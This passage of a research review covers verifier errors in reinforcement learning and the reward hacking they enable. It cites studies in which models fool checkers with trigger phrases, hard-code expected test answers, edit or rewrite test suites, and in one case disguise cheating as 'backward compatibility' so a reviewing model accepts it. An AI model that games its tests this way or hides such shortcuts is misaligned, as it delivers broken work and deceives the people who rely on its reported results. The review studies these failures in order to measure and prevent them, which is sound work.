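|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 1% | 20% |
| The probability of each output separately | 5% | 95% |
| Only how often the model uses the trick | 97% | 0.6% |

If training can adjust each output separately, right answers keep their large majority among accepted outputs. If it can adjust only the model's general habit, the result depends on the average reward of each habit. The trick earns 1 on average and honest work earns 0.2, so the odds of using the trick rise by a factor of exp(0.8/0.1), or nearly 3,000.

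Real training falls between these extremes, because a model can also get better at honest work. If its honest attempts were right 95% of the time, the trick would earn only 0.05 more, and the trick's odds would rise by a factor of about 1.6. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether the model learns the skill faster than the trick.

GRPO also reinforces the trick, because it compares outputs within a group. Suppose a group of 16 outputs contains one that uses the trick and 15 honest attempts, three of them right. The trick and the three right answers each have an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the 12 wrong answers has about −0.58. The honest attempts average about −0.12, so the update makes the trick much more likely and whatever the honest attempts have in common slightly less likely.

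Gaps in test suites often give a model much less to exploit during training. The merge sort that crashes on an empty list earns the same reward as a correct one, so a model that can write both gains nothing from the bug. The bug also doesn't help with other tasks, such as checking whether a date is valid. By contrast, the opening phrase that fools a judge works on every question, including those the model can't answer. If every test suite had the same gap, though, a model could learn one way to pass them all.

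Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for false positives to spread. Let H stand for false positives, G for right outputs and N for rejected ones. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that logarithm fastest. If q is the share of accepted outputs that are false positives, then q grows exactly when

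(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive when the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour false positives over right answers. The second term is never negative. It arises because false positives contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. In the example with three logits, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so false positives spread only if they already make up more than half of accepted outputs. When tasks share weights, the first term can be positive, so even rare false positives can spread. The condition applies at a single moment in training and assumes exact gradients and a verifier that never rejects right answers.

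Moya and colleagues demonstrated the effect using an ordinary program as the verifier. They had Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but errors before them, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were right.

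The verifier judged the last two digits correctly every time, so this was under-specification. The trick was unusually easy to learn because the hint appeared in every prompt and 30% of the examples used to prepare the model before GRPO were already false positives. The experiment shows that a model can exploit an incomplete program in this way, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

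Moya and colleagues also prove that the outputs and rewards from training aren't enough to tell which accepted outputs are wrong, because the same outputs and rewards could occur whether all the accepted outputs are right or many are wrong. Telling them apart requires other information about correctness. In the experiments below, that information comes from a second, stricter verifier.

### What random errors do

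Random errors provide a baseline. Suppose the verifier accepts right outputs at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f, whatever else the outputs contain. A right output then earns t on average and a wrong one earns f. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the difference affects learning:

J = t − f = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

This quantity is known as Youden's index. It equals 1 for a perfect verifier. If the verifier accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 30% of right ones, J is 0.4, and the average push towards right answers is 40% as strong. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the factor somewhat.)

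*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training under such errors. In its model, wrong outputs die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, training favours neither correct nor wrong outputs. As long as J is positive, random errors mainly affect how long training takes.

Some results in Gupta and Joshi's survey fit this well. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%. When they flipped half the rewards, which makes J zero, the model did not learn.

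Other results fit less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. False positives can also do more harm than false negatives at the same J. In Rad and colleagues' code-generation experiments at J = 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors. With a KL penalty, training can settle at a point that depends on J, so more steps may not recover the lost accuracy.

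The larger problem with J is that it assumes fixed error rates. A model that learns to trigger false positives raises f as it trains, so the initial value of J can be misleading. J also can't be negative for a verifier that accepts every correct output, because then J = 1 − f. According to the theory, such a verifier might slow or stall training but should never make the model worse.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

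Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when a verifier's errors follow a pattern. The tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They added one error at a time to the exact checker and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. The questions were new at every step, so memorising answers would not help. The table gives accuracy on separate test questions, with one attempt per question.

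| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

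Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. Even when the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, the models learned to avoid rejection. Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every output then received the same reward, so the models had little to learn from and accuracy levelled off. In a plateau like this, the true reward rises but stops short of the level that training with a correct verifier reaches.

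The two trigger words had very different effects, although the verifier treated them alike. With "Certainly", the models started a response with the word and then mostly solved the problem correctly. With "python", they wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented result. They got the arithmetic wrong when they answered in this style, so the true reward fell, which is a collapse. The verifier never rejected a right answer in this experiment, so J could not have been negative.

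Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with two measurements taken before training. The initial trigger frequency is the share of outputs that contain the trigger. The conditional advantage is

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over outputs y that contain trigger t,

where A* is the advantage an output would have under the exact verifier. In a group of 16 with four right answers, suppose two outputs contain the trigger. If one is right and one wrong, C is the average of +1.73 and −0.58, or about 0.58. If both are wrong, C is −0.58.

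To test the explanation, they used three-word phrases as triggers. They sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained model, kept the phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them, and did a separate training run for each of about 60 phrases. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
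| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau, because the model could use them while solving the problem. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start of training. When the model was rewarded for "reason step by", it repeated its instructions over and over and gave no answer. A rarer phrase such as "let me verify" did little harm, because rewards for right answers made it less frequent before the model could learn to rely on it.

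This test covered a narrow range of frequencies, with only one run per phrase, so the boundary between harmless and disastrous triggers is uncertain. Two other results support the general idea. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. With the original models, a "python" trigger that worked only half the time also did little harm. That fits the earlier comparison of average rewards, because a trick that earns 0.5 on average earns less than honest attempts once they succeed more than half the time.

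The initial error rate predicted much less. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers the verifier accepted, so it accepted errors on only one side of the right number. The initial false positive rate fell, but the final results got worse, probably because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

They also tried switching to the exact verifier at regular intervals. When they used it on one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. With the "python" trigger, the model still collapsed at that interval, though a little more slowly, and they had to use the exact verifier on every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the steps with the exact verifier.

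The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. But the researchers chose these errors and made them apply to every question. Real test suites have unplanned gaps that may differ from one task to the next.

### Training on a real test suite

Zhang studied gaps of that kind by comparing two sets of runs that differed only in the tests that supplied the reward. One used the few original MBPP tests, and the other used the much larger group of extra tests from MBPP+. In each set, he trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 programming tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds and no KL penalty.

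The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than those trained on the stricter tests. On 292 new tasks, which Zhang always graded with extended tests, the models trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward but did not detectably reduce the models' ability.

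False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could be chance. About half of these false positives were real mistakes, according to the audit described earlier.

In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so wrong code received all of the positive advantage. Even so, the model doesn't seem to have learned a general trick. For the most persistent error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. Untrained models already made most of the recurring mistakes. Training therefore seems to have preserved errors the model already made, which is what we would expect if each gap in the verifier is specific to one task.

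The experiment had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a loss is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Zhang set the margin at 1.5 points. The upper 95% confidence bound on the loss was 0.75 points, which is below the margin but doesn't show that the loss was zero. Both sets of models improved by only about 2 points on the new tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. If the models had improved more, the choice of tests might also have mattered more.

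Scale is another limitation. Zhang repeated the experiment with models of 1.3 and 1 billion parameters from two other families, and the share of false positives did not grow in those either. He then ran both for 800 steps with three seeds each and again found no growth. This longer test is good evidence for the 1.3-billion-parameter model but weak evidence for the smaller one, where a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected. We can't tell from any of these runs what a much larger model would learn from the same tests.

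### A logic checker that models learned to exploit

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, got a different result with another deterministic checker. Each of their tasks describes a set of trains labeled eastbound or westbound, and the model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels. For example, if the eastbound train has a red car and the westbound train has a blue one, a good rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

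The checker runs the model's rule on the listed trains and compares the results with the labels. An answer that only lists labels, such as "train 0 is eastbound", also passes, but it explains nothing and can't classify a new train. This is the look-up program from the discussion of test suites. It is easy to write here because the prompt contains all the inputs and expected results, and it passes on every task, including those where the model can't find a rule.

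Helff and colleagues wrote a second checker that closes this gap. It gives every train and car a new name, leaves colours and other attributes unchanged, and tests the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails.

They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with each checker. In the run with the original checker, both checkers' scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original checker's score kept rising while the stricter one's levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points, on a reward with a maximum of 10. In the run with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

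This contradicts the claim that the errors of ordinary programs stay passive. The original checker evaluated every label correctly, yet training produced more and more false positives. The true reward stopped rising but did not fall, so the result was closer to Egashira and colleagues' plateau than to overoptimisation.

The renaming check is also incomplete. A rule that happens to pick out the right trains by some combination of colours and lengths would still pass, even if it failed on new trains. The check removes one shortcut that works on every task, and that was enough to keep the two scores from diverging in this run.

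Helff and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in finished models. GPT-5-mini used it on none of 1,000 tasks at its lowest reasoning effort, on 32 at medium and on more than 80 at its highest. GPT-5-nano used it on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never used it, although they solved very few of the hard tasks, so failing at tasks isn't enough to make a model use the shortcut.

The researchers attribute the difference to RLVR, but they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two Olmo 3 models known to have undergone RLVR never used the shortcut either. Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training than its predecessor, used it on 13 tasks. The controlled experiment is stronger evidence of causation, but it tested only one model on one kind of task, with one run per checker.

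### Rules and models as maths verifiers

*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of verifier. It begins with programs that use hand-written rules to compare a maths answer with a reference. When these programs accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but on average they rejected 14% of right answers, often because the format differed. For example, a program may not recognise "180 minutes" as equal to "3 hours".

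To recover some of the correct answers that the rules missed, they had a small language model recheck whatever the rules rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with different versions of this system and measured its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. The best result was 55.1% with rules alone and 58.3% when they added an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The learned verifier therefore helped, even though it could make errors that the model being trained might exploit.

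Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned that verifier. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But when a model was trained against it, the reward rose sharply at around step 450 while the scores from GPT-4o, used as the true reward, did not. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and its accuracy on the benchmarks then collapsed.

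The verifier that did better on ordinary answers was thus worse for training, at least if training continued long enough. Before the collapse, the model reached 58.1%, almost the same as with the original verifier. A developer who checked accuracy regularly could have kept that earlier version of the model.

A test with deliberately bad answers suggests that fine-tuning made the verifier easier to fool. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of answers made of empty symbols, up from 23.6%, and 35.0% of answers that began with a phrase designed to mislead it, up from 21.7%. But the original verifier also had high error rates on this test, and the model didn't exploit that verifier during the run. A weakness found in advance may do no harm if the model never produces an answer that triggers it, or may do harm only in a longer run.

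The rules had few false positives for training to reinforce, and no single trick seems to have got past them on every question. Throughout training, the reward from the rules alone stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment. This somewhat supports preferring rules to learned verifiers in maths, although GPT-4o is an imperfect standard. It agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, but Huang and colleagues did not check whether it still did so on the strange outputs that appear late in training, and Zhao and colleagues found that it sometimes accepts empty responses.

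### Exploitability and error rates

Egashira and colleagues' experiments most directly support Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that exploitability matters more than error rate. A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 3 points, while one that accepted only responses containing "python" lowered it almost to zero. The conclusion also explains the difference between the MBPP tests and the logic checker, although both were deterministic programs with gaps.

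A low error rate doesn't guarantee that training will go well, but error rates matter even when a model can't exploit the errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model had produced. Replacing 10% of the references lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. In another study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it had been before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

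The conclusion also risks being circular, because calling an error exploitable after a model has exploited it doesn't explain why the model did so. Gupta and Joshi class the gaps in the MBPP tests among the errors a model can't exploit, but the main evidence is that Zhang's small models didn't exploit them. To predict whether a model will exploit an error, a developer has to measure something before training. Conditional advantage and initial frequency are a start, but calculating them requires a known trigger and an exact verifier for at least a sample of outputs.

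Chance makes outcomes even harder to predict, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe. In one experiment in the survey, researchers trained a model against a judge ten times with different random seeds, and five runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. In another, researchers gave judges eight artificial biases. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

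The range of models is narrow too. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used maths tasks. Qwen models can respond unusually to bad rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. A Qwen model's tolerance of verifier errors may therefore not carry over to other models.

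Nearly all the trained models in the survey have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and Zhang's models have at most 1.5 billion. A larger model might write fewer faulty programs by accident, which would lower the share of false positives. It might also be more likely to discover a shortcut that works across many test suites. Zhang's experiment can't show which effect would be stronger, because his models never found such a shortcut.

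## When agents search for gaps in the tests or tamper with them

The models in Zhang's experiment passed weak tests by making ordinary mistakes, while the model that Helff and colleagues trained learned to write answers that suited their checker. Many current models also work as coding agents, which read files, run commands and try again when a test fails. An agent can look for a gap in the tests, and if it has permission, it can change the tests themselves. At least three behaviours can therefore end with a wrong program and a passing result:

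- In an honest pass, the model tries to solve the task and makes a mistake that no test covers. The merge sort that crashes on an empty list is an example.
- In test-fitting, the model writes code to satisfy the tests it can see, without solving the task. A "sorting" program that only stores the three expected answers does this.
- In tampering, the model changes the tests, the program that runs them or the statement of the problem, so that wrong work passes.

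The merge sort passes by accident because of a gap in the tests, but a model that stores the answers relies on that gap. Test-fitting thus makes under-specification something a model looks for. Inputs the model has never seen would expose both programs.

Adding more test inputs doesn't help against tampering, because a model that can replace the suite can substitute one that always reports a pass. The fault lies in access control, the rules about which files a program may read or change. Gupta and Joshi also list access to the verifier as a source of error separate from wrong reference answers, faulty extraction of answers and flaws in the checker.

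Test results alone can't show whether a program passed honestly or was fitted to the tests. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, point out that a program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones may just have a bug. Telling the two apart requires reading the code or designing the task so that an honest pass is impossible.

### Searching for wrong patches that pass

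To test what wrong code test suites accept, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the first round, with a single attempt, a wrong patch passed the project's own tests on 9 tasks, or 18.4%. In two further rounds, the model also received logs of its failures and succeeded on 5 more tasks. This brought the total to 14, or 28.5% as Rajan first reported it.

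The rise from 18.4% to 28.5% directly measures the effect of search pressure on a test suite, because the tasks, tests and attacking model stayed the same while only the number of attempts and the information available to the attacker changed. Unlike repeated honest sampling, the attacker could use logs from failed attempts to learn what the tests check. The earlier error bound doesn't cover candidates written this way. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the logs from the effect of more attempts.

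Rajan later corrected the total from 14 tasks to 11 (22.4%), because on three tasks the only patches that had passed turned out to be the correct fix. The corrected count after the first round is between 6 and 9, depending on how many of those three tasks came from that round. Stricter definitions give lower totals. A human reader labelled the passing patches as exploits on 8 tasks, and only 8.2% of tasks had a patch that failed on an input described in the issue.

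A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found many more gaps. It produced passing patches that behaved differently from the correct fix on 28 tasks in one run and 35 over three runs. Rajan had shown it 30 lines of the correct fix, and without them its success rate was 32.0%. Nobody read these patches, and some may be valid alternative solutions. Even so, the results suggest that a suite's rate of exploitable tasks depends on the attacker, how long it searches and what information it has.

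Newer benchmarks vary widely in how easily they can be exploited. Rajan gave Sonnet 5.5 one attempt at each task without the tests and at least one with them. The model found exploits for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. One of its passing patches was a look-up table of the 16 queries used in the tests, like the sorting program with stored answers. It also found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE 1.1, another set of software tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, it found exploits for only 2 of 62 tasks, and only after reading the verifier.

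These attacks show which wrong patches a test suite would accept, but models may not submit such patches when asked to solve the task. Rajan therefore checked 1,344 passing patches by five of the highest-scoring models on DeepSWE 1.1 and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. This is a lower bound, because he counted only errors that several AI reviews agreed on. In the SWE-smith training data, he confirmed 324 wrong fixes among 5,016 attempts (6.5%). We can't compare these percentages directly with the attack rates, because they are shares of patches rather than tasks, but they give no sign that models routinely use every gap a determined attacker can find.

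In the first version of the audit, which covered 134 model submissions, models passed the exploitable tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. This seemed to be evidence that agents search for gaps in the tests, but in the later analysis, randomly chosen groups of tasks produced a difference that large 8% of the time. Much of the difference probably arises because some tasks are easier to pass, whether the patch is right or wrong.

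### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models put passing the tests ahead of doing the task, without being told to attack the tests. It uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, with tests that Claude Sonnet 4 changed to contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, one expected result is wrong, so a test might, for example, require f(2) to equal 5 when it should be 4. In the "conflicting" version, the suite contains both the original test and a contradictory copy, so f(2) must equal both 4 and 5.

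For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered suite that accepted the original fix or the unmodified code. The models could read and edit the tests, and could resubmit after seeing which tests had failed. The researchers instructed them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. A model could therefore pass only by writing a program or changing a test in a way that violated these instructions.

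The altered suites contain a false judgement, like the wrong entry for 1900 in the leap-year example, rather than a gap in coverage, and they reject every correct program. The pass rate on these tasks therefore measures how readily a model will fit or change the tests when honest work can't succeed. We can infer little from it about how easily ordinary suites accept wrong programs.

On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The models cheated much less on the LiveCodeBench problems, which involve a single file and which they attempted without tools. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off problems there.

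More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut can require a good understanding of the code.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder passed mostly by editing the tests, which is tampering. GPT-5 and o3 also edited tests, but they often wrote code that recognised a particular test or returned different results for the same input on successive calls. Some of their programs returned values that counted as equal to anything. This leaves the test file unchanged but makes the test's comparison meaningless, so it falls somewhere between test-fitting and tampering.

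Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored those scores and prevented edits. It helped most with Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing. But models could still see the tests and fit their code to them. Hiding a test file isn't always enough either, since Rajan's attacker learned about the tests from its failures. Feedback had a small effect in *ImpossibleBench* too, where allowing several submissions raised the average score on the solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

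Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on some tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one. The loosest prompt told models to pass all the tests, so a model could reasonably have treated the tests as part of the specification. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time with a prompt that only asked them to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting it end the task and ask for human help lowered the rate further, to 9%, but the same option reduced Opus 4.1's rate much less.

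### Models from 2026

Recent models differ sharply in how often they cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), each model worked through 120 coding episodes in which a test contradicted the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the bad test in 238 of their 240 episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 episodes, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which the researchers added as an exploratory case, cheated in all 120. Both cheated by rewriting the solution to satisfy the bad test, never by editing the test file, so making the tests read-only would not have stopped them.

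GPT-5.6 Sol clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of its 103 cheating episodes. Its answers to questions about its own conduct did not help predict this behavior. It never chose the shortcut in the 200 written dilemmas the researchers gave it.

Anthropic's own tests show some improvement between two earlier models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the company's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt warned against cheating, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

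An agent's ability to find a shortcut is separate from its willingness to use it. *CheatBench* (2026) plants clues that an agent could use to cheat on tasks such as protein design and creative writing. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, found fewer of the clues than newer agents such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and acted on fewer of those they found. Most of these tasks don't involve test suites, but the results suggest that the next generation of models may find gaps that were too obscure for the last. The results for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 show that greater ability needn't lead to more cheating, at least when the conflict is this plain.

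### How often a model tries to cheat, and what honest work earns

Two experiments with tampering varied how inclined a model is to cheat at the start of training and how much honest work earns.

Khalifa and colleagues built their environment around the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test that checks its answer, and it can edit both. It can solve the problem, change the target to an easier one, or make the test accept anything. The proxy reward depends on the test. The true reward, which the researchers never used in training, comes from an exact check against the original problem.

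They first trained eight models with GRPO alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game, although all of them could have tampered from the start.

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on solutions from a stronger one. To copy this practice, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, even though nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat.

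The models still rarely cheated after this fine-tuning. But during reinforcement learning, two that had previously stayed honest, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, came to cheat in 80% to 90% of their outputs at the peak and over 96% in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same reinforcement learning produced almost no cheating. This is good evidence that a few bad examples caused the change. However, Llama 3.1 8B stayed honest even after the contaminated fine-tuning.

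In another test, the researchers used 2,000 fine-tuning examples and varied the share that involved cheating. When the share was 5%, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a cheating rate of about 19%. When it was 10% or 20%, the rate reached roughly 50%. Llama 3.2 3B ended at about 80% in every case, but got there sooner with a larger share of cheating examples.

The habit also carried over to other tasks in a different form. On HumanEval, where the models could see up to three tests per problem, they began to copy the expected results into their code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of passing programs that did this or something similar rose from 4% before any of the training to 41% afterwards. GPT-5-nano classified the programs, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial. A permission error in one training environment may teach a model to fit tests elsewhere.

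In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied the reward for honest work. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The models received a reward of 0.5 if their program compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. They were also allowed to rewrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested it.

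Both models went through the same phases in all five runs with different random seeds:

- For about 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests but gained little, because they wrote real tests that their own programs failed.
- Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, usually without success.
- After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, but now with checks that could not fail. This soon made up most of their outputs.

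A developer who inspected the run at step 20 might have concluded that the model had tried tampering and given it up.

The rewards explain why the models returned to cheating. If honest programs always compile, and pass all the tests with probability p, they earn 0.5 + 3p on average. A successful rewrite earns 3.5, which is 3(1 − p) more, so a model that solves 10% of the problems gains 2.7 by cheating, while one that solves 90% gains only 0.3. Wu and Tang tested this explanation by switching to easier problems. Phi-4-mini then kept solving them honestly, but Llama 3.2 3B, which solved fewer, still went back to cheating. When the researchers limited how many correct programs could influence each update, both models returned to cheating sooner.

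By the end of the main experiment, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of test problems when it had write access to the tests. Without that access, it solved only 1.2% of them because it had stopped learning to program. A copy trained without permission to rewrite the tests solved 15.2%. Wu and Tang describe the write access as a permission error that they introduced on purpose. They acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler than their proposed method, which lowers the reward when a model's internal activity resembles shortcut-taking.

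### When models are slow to learn exploits

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a less successful attempt to produce cheating. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in their verifiers, and gave each problem a secure verifier as well. The difference between the two verifiers' rewards was meant to measure how much a model cheated. The problem descriptions included hints that let a model work out each flaw.

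Researchers trained several Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits, the difference between the two rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Many of the apparent exploits were honest attempts with bugs that the weaker tests didn't cover, so counting every such difference as cheating would have overstated how much the models cheated.

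The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

Qwen 3 models sometimes cheat more than this. When Wu and Tang gave Qwen3-8B permission to rewrite the tests, it ended up cheating on 75.2% of problems. One likely reason is that a single method worked on every problem in their experiment, whereas EleutherAI spread 26 kinds of flaw across its collection. The two projects also used different training settings and problems, so this comparison can't confirm that explanation.

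### Three estimates of one model's ability

Cheating can also make it hard to tell what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The table gives METR's estimates for three ways of treating these attempts.

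| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The first estimate, which follows METR's usual practice, may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

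The choice matters for how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observes that 11.3 hours would put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the general trend, it believes that the model's abilities are not far beyond those of its leading competitors. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

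Even the lowest estimate depends on METR's ability to detect cheating, because any attempt it misses counts as a success. Cheating is difficult to detect in large projects. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to review transcripts of successful cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of cases on the LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the task was to make a program stop relying on outdated settings, but the altered test passed only if the outdated setting took priority. The agent wrote code to match the test and called this backward compatibility, and the reviewing model accepted the explanation.

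## Which forms of Goodhart's law apply to each failure

Three examples of Goodhart's law are a program that passes its tests but crashes on an empty list, a judge that approves a bare opening phrase, and an agent that rewrites its own tests. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. His remark doesn't explain why the collapse happens. The cause matters for verifiers because some causes only slow the rise in true reward, while others make it fall.

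Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four causes. They imagine a regulator who wants to achieve a goal but can act only on a proxy for it:

- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high proxy partly means choosing lucky noise.
- In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to unusual cases in which the proxy and the goal no longer have their old relationship.
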